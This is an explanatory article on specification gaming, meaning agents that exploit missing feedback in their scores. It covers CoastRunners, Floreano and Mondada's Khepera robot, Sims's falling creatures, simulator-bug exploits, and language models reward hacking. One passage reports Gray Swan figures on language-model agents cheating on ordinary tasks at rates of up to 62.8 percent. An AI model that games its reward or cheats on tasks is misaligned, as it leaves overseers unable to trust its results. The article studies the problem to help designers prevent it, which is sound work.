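# How trained agents exploit missing feedback: evolution, reinforcement learning and language models

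## What specification gaming is and how missing feedback invites it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the designer intended. It can occur whenever people produce an agent by scoring its attempts, whether the agent is a simulated creature, a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. In reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward, researchers mostly call it reward hacking, and the two terms mean the same thing here. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material.

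OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual first example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a good score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

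The learning algorithm worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, in this case a badly designed shaping reward. A shaping reward is given for steps toward a goal, to make the goal easier to learn. It leaves the best policy unchanged if it is potential-based, meaning that it is given only for the change in some quantity determined by the agent's situation. If the boat had gained points for distance covered along the track and lost them for distance given up, a full circle would have earned no net points (ignoring any discounting of later rewards).

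Specification gaming still matters in 2026 because the most capable language models still do it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites reward hacking documented in the model cards for recent releases, and real-world incidents that resulted from it.

### How training arrives at an exploit

An evolutionary algorithm breeds agents through replication, variation and selection, all three of which it needs (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). The researcher starts with a population of candidates, each stored as a digital genome. The genome may hold the weights of a neural network that steers a robot, the instructions of a program, or the agent's morphology, meaning its shape, joints, materials and sensor placement. The computer runs every candidate through a trial, then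 uses the fitness function to score each candidate as a whole. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance walked before the first fall. The algorithm copies the high-scoring candidates with small random changes, drops the rest and starts again.

The fitness function gives the whole trial a single score, so a robot that walks quickly and then spends most of its time against a wall can tie with one that walks slowly throughout. Some digital evolution systems have no explicit fitness function. Their organisms compete for memory or processor time, and the ones that copy themselves fastest tend to fill the population.

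Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent through its own attempts. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that arrives during or after its actions. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. The training algorithm changes the policy so that actions which preceded high reward become more likely. What training is meant to maximise is the total over an episode (one run from start to finish), which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write as the return:

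G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value J(π) of a policy π is its average return.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, each action is the next piece of text, and the reward often comes only at the end. A reward is called verifiable when an automatic check computes it, for instance by running unit tests on a program or comparing a result with a known answer.

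Neither procedure compares the behaviour with the designer's purpose. The algorithm has a record of what the agent did and a score, and it makes behaviour that led to higher scores more common. Lehman and colleagues remark that evolution has neither foresight nor intention, and the boat's policy didn't need them either. Early in training, near-random steering presumably hit a target now and then. Changes to the policy that brought more hits persisted, and such changes can eventually produce a tight loop round three targets.

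Specification gaming does not require an especially good search. Skalse and colleagues define optimisation only as a process that produces a series of policies and tends towards those with a higher proxy reward. The proxy is the reward that designers actually use because they cannot write down the true one. A better search can make the problem worse, however. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may reach an intricate solution that a weak one would have missed. A large language model may also recognise the loophole it uses, but training does not require it to.

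### Where the score and the intention part

"Feedback gap" is a working label, not an established term, for situations in which the measured score or the agent's senses do not register something that matters.

If a situation s has value U(s) to the designer and earns a score M(s), then a feedback gap in the score is a region of situations across which M(s) stays constant at some level m while U(s) falls. A harmless situation and a disastrous one inside that region earn the same score.

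The region invites an exploit if training can reach it through actions or mutations that it is likely to try, and if the score there is at least as high as the score for the intended behaviour. Since scores usually add up over time, the totals are what must be compared. An agent that spends T steps in a region with a reward of m per step collects m × T (without discounting), and this must at least match the total for doing the task properly.

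An exploit must meet that condition to survive thorough training, but in practice a weaker condition may be enough for an agent to adopt one. If a task deducts points for mistakes, an agent that is still learning loses points whenever it tries, so it scores better by staying in a region where the score is zero. This is true even if a fully trained policy would score well above zero. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is well known for converging on suboptimal policies.

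Nobody can observe U directly outside the laboratory, but researchers who build their own test environments can at least write down a stand-in for it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) did this with a set of small test worlds that have a reward visible to the agent and a separate performance function. Two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well after some tuning, but they did poorly on the performance function in the environments built to test specification problems. The paper treats this as expected, since neither agent has any mechanism for noticing the difference between the reward and the performance function.

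The words "at least" in the exploit condition allow ties. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter test, calling two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a robot that cleans all three rooms scores 2. Skipping the kitchen leaves the score at 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2. No change of behaviour raises the score while lowering the true value, so this reward is unhackable by their definition.

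The kitchen may still stay dirty. The robot gets the same reward whether or not it cleans the kitchen, so training doesn't favor cleaning it. If the reward drops by 0.1 points per room cleaned to account for battery use, skipping the kitchen scores 1.8 and cleaning it scores 1.7. If the reward covers only the attic, the problem arises even without this penalty. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer, scores 0.

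When two behaviours get the same score, something else decides which one the search settles on, such as which it finds first. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. If both score the same, the search will therefore tend to settle on the loophole.

Skalse and colleagues prove that writing rewards that pass the strict test is nearly impossible in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and when two such sums have different weights, some change in policy almost always raises one and lowers the other. For any finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem shows that a bad trade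 exists somewhere, but not that training will find it, so there is a separate requirement that the region be reachable. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether limited optimisation of a hackable proxy can be safe.

Other definitions of reward hacking differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if training on the proxy gives it a lower true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. Under this definition, a robot that skips the kitchen would not be reward hacking if the base policy cleaned only one room. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking state by state, as occurring wherever the proxy reward for an action greatly exceeds the true reward.

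That last definition also includes wrongly inflated scores. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that exploited a flaw in the simulated physics to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Such cases are specification gaming, but "missing feedback" better describes a narrower class, in which the score fails to fall when it should.

### Three kinds of gap

The first is a gap in scoring, where the score leaves something out. In CoastRunners, M rose as the boat collected points, but it was flat with respect to progress, because a target earned the same points whether or not the boat was any nearer the finish. Gaps in scoring are easy to create by accident. Krakovna and colleagues describe a block-stacking task in which the designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would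 also have needed to score at least the red block's orientation and its alignment with the blue block beneath.

An agent has a gap in sensing when it cannot detect something that matters. If two situations produce the same observation, a policy without memory has to treat them alike, however different they are.

Gaps in what an agent senses and gaps in its score can occur separately, and they have different effects. What the agent senses limits what its policy can do, while the score determines which policies training favours. In one experiment from the Lehman collection, digital organisms could not sense the end of a nutrient trail, but the score still penalised stepping off it. Selection could therefore favour organisms that stopped in time, and one run evolved an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. By contrast, better sensors would not have led the boat to finish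 the race, because finishing would still not have been rewarded. When a designer computes the score from the agent's own sensors, whatever the sensors miss is also missing from the score.

The remaining kind is stopped measurement, where the score is recorded normally up to some point and nothing after it counts. A limit on processor time, for example, does not count the time a program spends asleep. The most common case is the end of an episode. Formally, this is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave once it enters, and any rewards or penalties that might have followed are lost. If the agent can end the episode, and the rest of it would have lowered its score, ending early gives it a higher total. Truncation differs because an outside limit on time or length stops the run or answer. The task may be only half done, so the designer has to decide what score an unfinished attempt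 should get.

Many of the cases involve a blocked state, in which the agent's actions no longer make progress because it is pressed against a wall, suspended, cut off or facing an impossible task. A blocked state does not imply a gap in feedback, since a robot against a wall may lose points every second. A gap arises when the agent keeps gaining points while blocked, its sensors do not register the wall, or the clock stops. The kind of gap suggests where to look for a repair. The first suggests a new term in the score, the second a sensor or some memory, and the third a rule for how to score a stopped run.

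### What the evidence can support

Much of what researchers know about these behaviours comes from stories they tell one another. To record such stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. It circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2020. The people who submitted the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, and the paper describes the accounts as fact-checked. The collection is therefore a good source on what happened in each experiment. It is a poor guide to how often such things happen, because the organisers chose surprising cases and an unknown number of duller ones never reached them, partly because, as they note, papers conventionally report the final successful experiment and leave out the failures before it. They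 leave a survey of how often researchers meet such surprises to future work.

DeepMind's list has the same limits. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. The list includes only cases that fit the definition of specification gaming and leaves out runs in which a flawed score did no harm, so neither it nor the Lehman collection can show how often flawed scores lead to gaming. The list also draws on the Lehman collection, so an anecdote that appears in both should be counted only once.

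Anecdotes can show that a behaviour is possible, and sometimes why it arose. If researchers close a loophole and the behaviour disappears in the next run, that is decent evidence that the loophole caused it. Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires attempts that weren't selected for their outcomes. In one early effort, cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) hand-built flawed proxy rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

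Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which language-model agents cheated on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, and the rates include all kinds of cheating, not just exploiting missing feedback.

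## Evolved robots that cannot sense what blocks them

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved a robot to drive around a corridor without hitting the walls. They ran every trial on a physical robot, when most researchers in the field relied on simulations. The robot's fitness was calculated from its own sensor readings, so a wall it failed to detect did not directly lower its score.

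The robot, Khepera, is round, 55 mm across, and moves on two wheels that can turn equally fast forwards and backwards. It has eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the opposite side. A small neural network converts the sensor readings into wheel speeds, and its only memory is a set of connections that feed its last outputs into its next ones. The corridor was a closed loop of about 80 by 50 cm. It was so narrow (8 to 12 cm) that some sensors were slightly active most of the time.

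One robot tested all 80 controllers in the population in turn. Each controller ran for 24 seconds, taking 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each. Between controllers, the robot moved at random wheel speeds for five seconds, so that the place where one controller finished was less likely to help or hurt the next. A generation took about 39 minutes, so the full 100 generations took roughly 65 hours.

The fitness function was

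Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

where all three variables lie between 0 and 1. V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels. Δv is the difference between their speeds, counting opposite directions as opposite signs, so it is 0 when the robot drives straight and large when it spins on the spot. The reading of the most active proximity sensor is i, which rises as the robot nears a wall. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a high value in one cannot make up for a zero in another. A motionless robot scores nothing even in open space. The square root makes small differences between the wheels expensive: a Δv of only 0.04 already takes 20 percent off the score.

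Floreano and Mondada used only quantities measured on the robot because they wanted a method that could eventually work in any environment, without an external observer to judge performance. As a result, the formula includes no measure of where the robot is or whether it has moved. V measures wheel speed, which usually but not always corresponds to distance covered.

In the first generations, the best robots moved straight ahead at about 2 mm/s, while most of the others rotated in place. By around the 50th generation, the best ones drove smooth, complete laps without touching the walls.

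### Why the robots drove forwards, and slowly

The formula gives the same score for driving in either direction, but in every run the robots soon evolved to drive towards the side with six sensors. According to Floreano and Mondada, robots that drove the other way tended to get stuck in sharp corners or failed to detect a sideways collision, and they soon disappeared from the population. Their paper *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* adds that these robots could not detect that they were stuck, because the two sensors on that side gave them too little information. The surviving robots still used the two rear sensors to change course when something approached from behind.

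Selection in this experiment could only change how the robot used a fixed body, while in experiments that evolve body shape it can also change where the sensors are. The preference for driving forwards is a real adaptation to the task, because the researchers wanted a robot that avoids walls and the robots that survived were the ones that could detect them.

The robots also never exceeded 48 mm/s out of a possible 80, even when the researchers continued evolution to the 200th generation. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the 300 ms between updates of the sensors and motors, during which the robot could not react. At 80 mm/s it would have covered 24 mm between updates, compared with about 14 mm at 48 mm/s, in a corridor that left as little as 25 mm of total clearance around its body. The lower speed was also a genuine adaptation, since a faster robot would often have hit walls before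 its sensors could register them. (Their later paper puts the cruising speed at about three quarters of the maximum, which doesn't match 48 out of 80.)

### What a blocked robot would score

When a robot is stuck against a wall it cannot detect, i stays low and the obstacle factor does not reduce its score. Since the backward drivers disappeared, some other part of the formula must have lowered their scores. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from the experiment. V is 0.6 for a moving robot, which corresponds to 48 mm/s, and Δv is the same throughout.

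| Situation | V | Δv | i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving freely | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Against an undetected wall, wheels almost stalled | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Against an undetected wall, wheels still spinning | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.48 |

A blocked robot with spinning wheels would score higher than one doing the task properly. Driving freely in such a narrow corridor nearly always activates some sensor slightly, while a wall that the sensors miss activates none. With these numbers, the spinning robot scores higher whenever its strongest reading stays below 0.1. Its advantage would probably be larger over a whole trial, because a robot doing laps must also slow down and turn. The published averages for the best robots reach only about 0.3.

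If the wall slows the wheels enough to bring V below 0.54, the blocked robot scores less than it would by driving freely. The robot still can't sense the wall, but its score now reflects the wall's effect on wheel speed. This works only if V comes from the wheels' measured rotation. If the researchers had used the speed that the network commanded, V would have stayed at 0.6 with the robot pressed against the wall.

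The experiment supports this explanation only in part. If blocked robots had scored as well as the bottom row of the table suggests, the backward drivers should have spread, so being blocked must have lowered their scores. But Floreano and Mondada do not say in either account whether blocked wheels stopped, slowed or slipped. A corner might also have held back one wheel more than the other, which raises Δv, or brought the robot's side within range of a sensor. Stalled wheels are the simplest explanation, but the papers do not establish it. A similar calculation applies to reinforcement-learning agents that press against a wall while reward accumulates.

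Floreano and Mondada came closer to rewarding useless wheel movement in their next experiment, described in the homing paper. They removed the factor for driving straight, leaving V(1 − i), and noted that a robot could then score reasonably well just by spinning in place far from the walls. They also gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 time steps and recharged when the robot crossed a black patch in one corner of the arena. The score accumulated at every step except those on the patch, up to a limit of 150 steps.

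A robot that spun in place until its battery ran out could therefore collect fitness for only 50 steps. One that scored half as much per step but kept recharging could collect up to one and a half times that total, minus the fitness it missed while in the charging area. Spinning in place still earned fitness, but the short battery life meant that a robot could earn more by recharging. The evolved robots learned to find the charging area and return to it periodically, although the fitness formula had no term for recharging.

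### Measuring wheel speed or distance

Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, distinguish between functional fitness, which measures the causes of a behaviour, and behavioural fitness, which measures its effects. For a walking robot, a functional score might compare the rhythm of the controller's signals with a desired pattern, while a behavioural score might be the distance walked. They note that a behavioural score can produce good results even when parts of the robot are worn or faulty, but the robot may do something the designer didn't expect, such as crawl. V in the Khepera formula is closer to a cause, and it tracks travel only while the wheels grip and nothing is in the way.

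In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas used a fitness function that measured how far along a track a simulated car had travelled after 500 time steps, based on five aim points that it had to reach in order. A car against a wall therefore gained nothing from spinning its wheels.

Togelius and Lucas gave one type of controller the car's position, velocity and orientation but no wall sensors, and all of its cars eventually got stuck on a wall. Getting stuck lowers a score based on distance, but the score doesn't help a car avoid getting stuck.

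The distance score also had a loophole, because it gave credit for approaching the next aim point as well as for the aim points reached. The fittest controller of this type drove into the box in the middle of the track, where it got close enough to the aim points on the left side to gain fitness without ever going round the box's left wall. This was specification gaming, and it resulted from how the score measured progress, not from wheel movement.

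### Finding another source of information

When an agent's score does fall in situations it cannot sense, selection can favour agents that get the information some other way. Floreano and Urzelai describe an earlier experiment in which a Khepera robot with a gripper had to pick up ping-pong balls. Its front sensors were too coarse to tell a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then rotated on the spot until they faced it. The turn swept the object across several neighbouring sensors, and their combined readings distinguished balls from walls. The robots then picked up balls and backed away from walls. Driving backwards isn't always a mistake or an exploit, since here it helped the robots collect balls as their designers intended.

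Memory can serve the same purpose. Floreano and Mondada compared their evolved controllers with a hand-designed Braitenberg vehicle, in which an active sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite one. When an obstacle activates both sides equally, both motors slow nearly to zero, and the vehicle gets stuck in front of a wall even though it detects the wall. The best evolved robots never got stuck this way, because their wheel speeds depended partly on what they had just been doing.

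The step-counting organism from the Lehman collection, a self-replicating program, relied on memory alone to stop at the end of its nutrient trail. Its sensors detected only whether it was on food and whether the trail turned left or right. Lehman and colleagues explain that the researchers had expected even the best possible organism to go one step past the end and incur a small penalty.

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, report that a single population evolved this step-counting mechanism, and they trace the changes that led to it. Organisms in their experiments needed information about past experience to make good decisions, so the researchers were looking for some use of memory, though not necessarily this one. Lehman and colleagues class the counter as a valid solution, which seems right because the designers wanted organisms to follow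 the trail and stop where it ended, and the score penalised any other behaviour. The solution may still be fragile, since an organism that always stops after the same number of steps would stop too soon on a longer trail.

### Routes learned by heart

An agent can memorise its moves instead of sensing its surroundings if its world never changes. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) evolved agents to navigate mazes in which an agent that hits an obstacle stops moving. The agents normally had eight sensors, four for the distance to nearby obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. To check whether the agents used these sensors or had memorised a series of moves, the researchers evolved two kinds of blind agent. One had no input and could rely only on its network's memory. The other had the same memory plus a simple counter that served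 as a clock.

Agents with only a counter and agents with no input both learned to reach the goal, but they took longer than agents with sensors. On a medium maze, agents with sensors needed 11.7 generations on average, those with only a counter needed 37.8, and those with no input needed 96.1. On a hard maze, the averages were 153.3, 597.4 and 1,154.7, though the number of generations varied widely between runs.

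The gap in speed suggests that the sighted agents were using their sensors, though they may also have memorised part of the route. Reaching the goal doesn't prove that an agent can sense where it is going. Starting each agent from a different place is a more direct test. Herel and colleagues state that the blind agents fail completely if they start from a slightly different point or if the task changes.

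A memorised route is specification gaming if the designer wanted an agent that can navigate, but it is enough if the aim is only to get through one maze from one starting point, where an agent without sensors has no alternative. Trials that always begin at the same point cannot show whether an agent is navigating or following a memorised route. Floreano and Urzelai likewise warn that if each trial of a physical robot starts from the same position, fitness may quickly reach its maximum while the behaviour fails to generalise.

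Togelius and Lucas measured how much a fixed start matters. They evolved neural networks whose only changing input was the time elapsed, so they received no information about the car or the track. With a fixed starting position, in most runs the car accelerated into the walls at an angle and speed that made it bounce round a little more than half of the track. The controllers often repeated one action for several hundred time steps. When the researchers varied the starting position slightly and turned the car by up to 30 degrees either way, the evolved cars mostly drove in circles and scored barely above zero.

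Randomising the start removed the reward for a memorised sequence but did not give the networks any way to find the walls. Of the five types of controller that Togelius and Lucas tried, only a neural network with simulated sensors on the car evolved good racing behaviour.

### Inputs that the task did not require

In a study by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, the agents could sense what they needed to but evolved to ignore it. The study examined how neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. As Lehman and colleagues recount, each agent met a series of objects and received a reward or a punishment when it ate one. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the network and the agents would have to learn them during their lifetimes.

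High-scoring networks evolved with almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. This worked because food and poison always alternated. A network could reverse its most recent reward to switch between eating and not eating, and so respond correctly every time without any information about the object in front of it.

This was gaming, since the experiment was meant to make the agents learn which objects were poisonous. A network that just alternated scored the same as one that had learned this, and it could be much simpler. The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order. If each object is equally likely to be food or poison, alternating is right only about half the time.

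The alternating networks and the step-counting organism received opposite verdicts, but both relied on a regularity in the training environment, and both would probably fail without it. The verdicts differ because the researchers wanted the organism to stop at the end of the trail, whereas alternating correctly let the networks avoid their intended task. An observer could not tell from the scores and the networks' wiring alone which behavior the researchers wanted.

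### Changing what agents can sense

If poor sensing causes agents to get stuck, better sensors should help, at least up to a point. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, varied the sensor length of simulated agents on a racetrack. These agents learned during a single run and did not evolve. Each had a round body and two sensors that detected only whether they were touching a wall. An agent whose body touched a wall got stuck and could only turn on the spot until both sensors were clear.

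The sensors ranged in length from 0.5 to 2 units, and a fast step covered about 0.6. An agent with the shortest sensors could therefore go from detecting nothing to touching a wall in one move, much as a fast Khepera could have done between updates. Longer sensors gave earlier warning, but the extra length stopped helping once they detected a wall almost all the time, because a reading that hardly ever changes carries little information. Such constant readings may also have made it harder for a stuck agent to get free.

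Langer and Ay measured success as the share of 20,000 steps in which an agent was not stuck. Agents that moved at random averaged about 8 percent, those that had to learn to predict the results of their actions averaged 15.2 percent, and those that could use their recorded experience directly for prediction averaged 33.8 percent. Even this last group was stuck about two thirds of the time. A separate input signaled when an agent was touching a wall, and the training procedure was designed to make contact less likely, so the agents were not gaming a gap in their feedback. Most of them didn't learn to avoid contact well.

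In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) studied missing senses in evolving populations that sometimes exceeded 60,000 agents. They switched whole senses on or off, so the results show what happens when a sense is missing but not how the effect changes as the sense gradually improves. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, inaccurately describes them as varying the quality of the agents' sensors.

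There was no fitness function; agents survived and multiplied if they gathered enough water, energy and biomass, the material they needed to reproduce. On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents without a compass sometimes wandered onto land, could not find their way back to water and died there. Their biomass stayed on the beach, where the agents in the sea could not reach it, so those agents gradually lost the means to reproduce. In one typical run, the population died out after about 185,000 steps.

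After about 150,000 steps in one run with a compass, some agents began to travel from the sea to the beach and back. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the accumulated biomass, and the population survived for the full 2 million. Across five map sizes, with four runs per size for each condition, such trips emerged in 17 of 20 runs with a compass and 1 of 20 without. On the three smallest maps, all 12 populations without a compass died out, compared with 4 of the 12 with one.

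The trips are a real adaptation because the agents had to find food and return to water to survive. They could not raise a separate score by getting stuck on land, so nothing offset the harm to their survival when they failed to sense the way back.

The compass was less useful on maps with a lake or a channel. Among populations with a compass, two of four died out on the lake map and one of four on the channel map, but none died out on the island or isthmus maps. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent on the island or isthmus can always reach water by going straight east or west, while no such simple rule works on the lake and channel maps. The agents had no memory, so they could not compensate by keeping track of where they had been.

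## Evolved bodies that exploit what the score leaves out

Most of the agents so far, like Khepera, had a fixed body and fixed sensors. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims created virtual creatures whose bodies evolved too. They were made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a single genome described both the blocks and the network that moved them.

The genome was a graph in which each node described a block, including its size, how its joint could move and how many times to repeat it. Each node also contained a smaller graph of the block's sensors, neurons and muscle outputs, so a genome that repeated a leg also repeated its sensors and local controller. On land, every face of every block had a contact sensor, so adding a block changed what the creature could detect. Mutations could resize blocks, add them or connect them differently. Sims typically used populations of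 300, kept the best fifth in each generation and ran evolution for 50 to 100 generations.

If the body b is fixed, a search can raise the score M(b, π) only by changing the controller π. If the body can evolve, the search can change both. Every exploit that works with the original body remains available as long as the search can still produce that body, and other bodies may allow new ones. For example, a tall body can fall to reach places that a short one would have to walk to. The body can also affect the measurement by changing how finely the simulator calculates movement and which contacts it detects.

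### Falling instead of walking

Sims scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving longer.

A simple calculation shows why height paid. When a uniform column of height h topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by h/2. Over a trial of T seconds, its average horizontal speed is therefore

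h / (2T)

In a ten-second trial, a falling column 2 metres tall would average 0.1 metres per second, and one 20 metres tall would average 1 metre per second. The controller doesn't have to do anything except perhaps start the fall. Each mutation that makes the body taller raises the score a little, so selection can favour taller bodies step by step. A robot with a fixed height of 2 metres could also fall over, but further training would not increase its score from falling.

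This was a gap in scoring, because speed from a fall counted the same as speed from muscles. The short trial also favored falling, since a creature lying flat may be unable to move any further but loses little if the trial ends soon afterwards. By the formula above, doubling the length of the trial would halve the score for a fall but leave a steady walker's average unchanged.

Sims fixed this by letting the creatures fall before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height. Without friction, the ground cannot push a creature sideways, so a toppling tower's centre of mass drops straight down.

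Sims took similar precautions for other tasks. For swimming, he gave more weight to speed late in the trial, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. In another experiment, two creatures competed for a cube, and each scored more for ending up closer to it than its opponent. To discourage tall creatures from falling onto the cube, he let the bodies settle first, then placed each one behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back.

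Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021) note in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots* that most studies of evolved robots ignore energy use, and they add a simulated battery whose use counts towards fitness. Such a battery would probably not have stopped Sims's creatures from falling, because a fall uses almost no motor power. Dividing distance by energy consumed, which Sims suggested as a future measure of efficiency, could even make falling score better. To prevent this, the score would have to include the energy stored in the starting posture.

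### Jumping without leaving the ground

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed an algorithm that evolves a robot's body and neural network together, starting from simple structures and adding to them. Lehman and colleagues describe Krčah's attempts to breed creatures that jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally it also produced tall, static towers, which scored well without moving because the score did not account for the starting height of the centre of gravity.

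Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A static tower now gained nothing from its height, since its bottom block stayed where it was. But some very tall creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. They had a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole. Such a creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. The new score measured only the height of the foot, so the fall of the other end of the body did not count against the creature.

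The table below compares three ways of scoring a jump, in centimetres. The jumper's dimensions come from the account of the experiment, and the other two bodies are illustrative.

| Body | Highest centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Highest point of whichever block is lowest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Static tower, 100 cm tall | 50 | 0 | 0 |
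| Heavy head on a 70 cm pole, somersaults | about 70 | about 70 | about 0 |

The jumper ranks first only in the last column. Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, which matches that column if "lowest" means lowest at each moment. Subtracting the starting height of the centre of gravity would also have excluded the tower and the pole, but then a creature that started folded up could score by standing up.

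Even with a better definition of jumping, creatures can exploit errors in the simulator. Some of Sims's jumpers knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Every part of the creature was off the ground in the simulation, so no measure of height could have distinguished this from a real jump, and Sims had to fix the collision code.

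Some odd features of evolved bodies are leftovers rather than exploits. One of Krčah's swimming creatures had a tiny fin on its back that seemed carefully placed but was the remnant of a large block from early in the creature's evolution. Mutation could not delete body parts in this system, so when the block began to get in the way, selection favoured shrinking it and moving it to where it did least harm.

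### Bodies that change the simulation

A simulator calculates movement in small time steps, and an object can pass into the ground between one step and the next. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, each built from cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting the length of the step to the number of cells. It used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable.

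Lehman and colleagues report that the robots shrank to only a few cells. The simulator's time steps were so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before it detected any contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back up to correct the error, which gave the robots energy they had not produced. They vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

A cell moving downwards at speed v can sink v × Δt before the next check, where Δt is the length of the step, so doubling the step doubles the depth it can reach. If the corrective force acts like a simple spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of that depth, so doubling the step would quadruple the energy.

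The missing signal here was contact with the ground, and the robots' shape determined how long it stayed missing. Because their bodies could evolve, the robots could lengthen the time step by losing cells, whereas a fixed body could only have exploited a step that was already too long. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce sinking. The minimum size limits how much a body can lengthen the step by losing cells, while the other two changes address the faulty physics.

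Sims had earlier run into a similar problem with swimmers. His first simulator calculated motion with a simple method that became inaccurate at high speeds, and some creatures moved unrealistically fast by twitching small body parts. The simulator he eventually published estimated its own error and adjusted the time step to match, and it shortened a step if objects would otherwise sink too far into each other. It checked the errors that occurred, whereas Cheney's simulator estimated stability from the number of cells, which evolution could change.

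Using an off-the-shelf physics engine may not avoid such problems. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which covers several efforts to replicate Sims's results on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in these engines and pitfalls in using them.

These exploits still occur. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a research group at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student who was evolving virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The graph of the best robot's fitness looked normal, rising over the generations and then levelling off. The student's supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulator.

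The post does not identify the bug or explain how the score was calculated, so it is unclear what signal was missing or whether the robot's shape mattered. But it does show that a normal-looking fitness curve is poor evidence of normal behaviour, because the curve records only the score, and an exploit can improve gradually just as a proper solution does.

### Robots with a disabled limb

Some of the best-known surprises in the Lehman collection involve robots with fixed bodies and a limb that didn't work. They show what a search over controllers can do when the usual way to complete a task is blocked.

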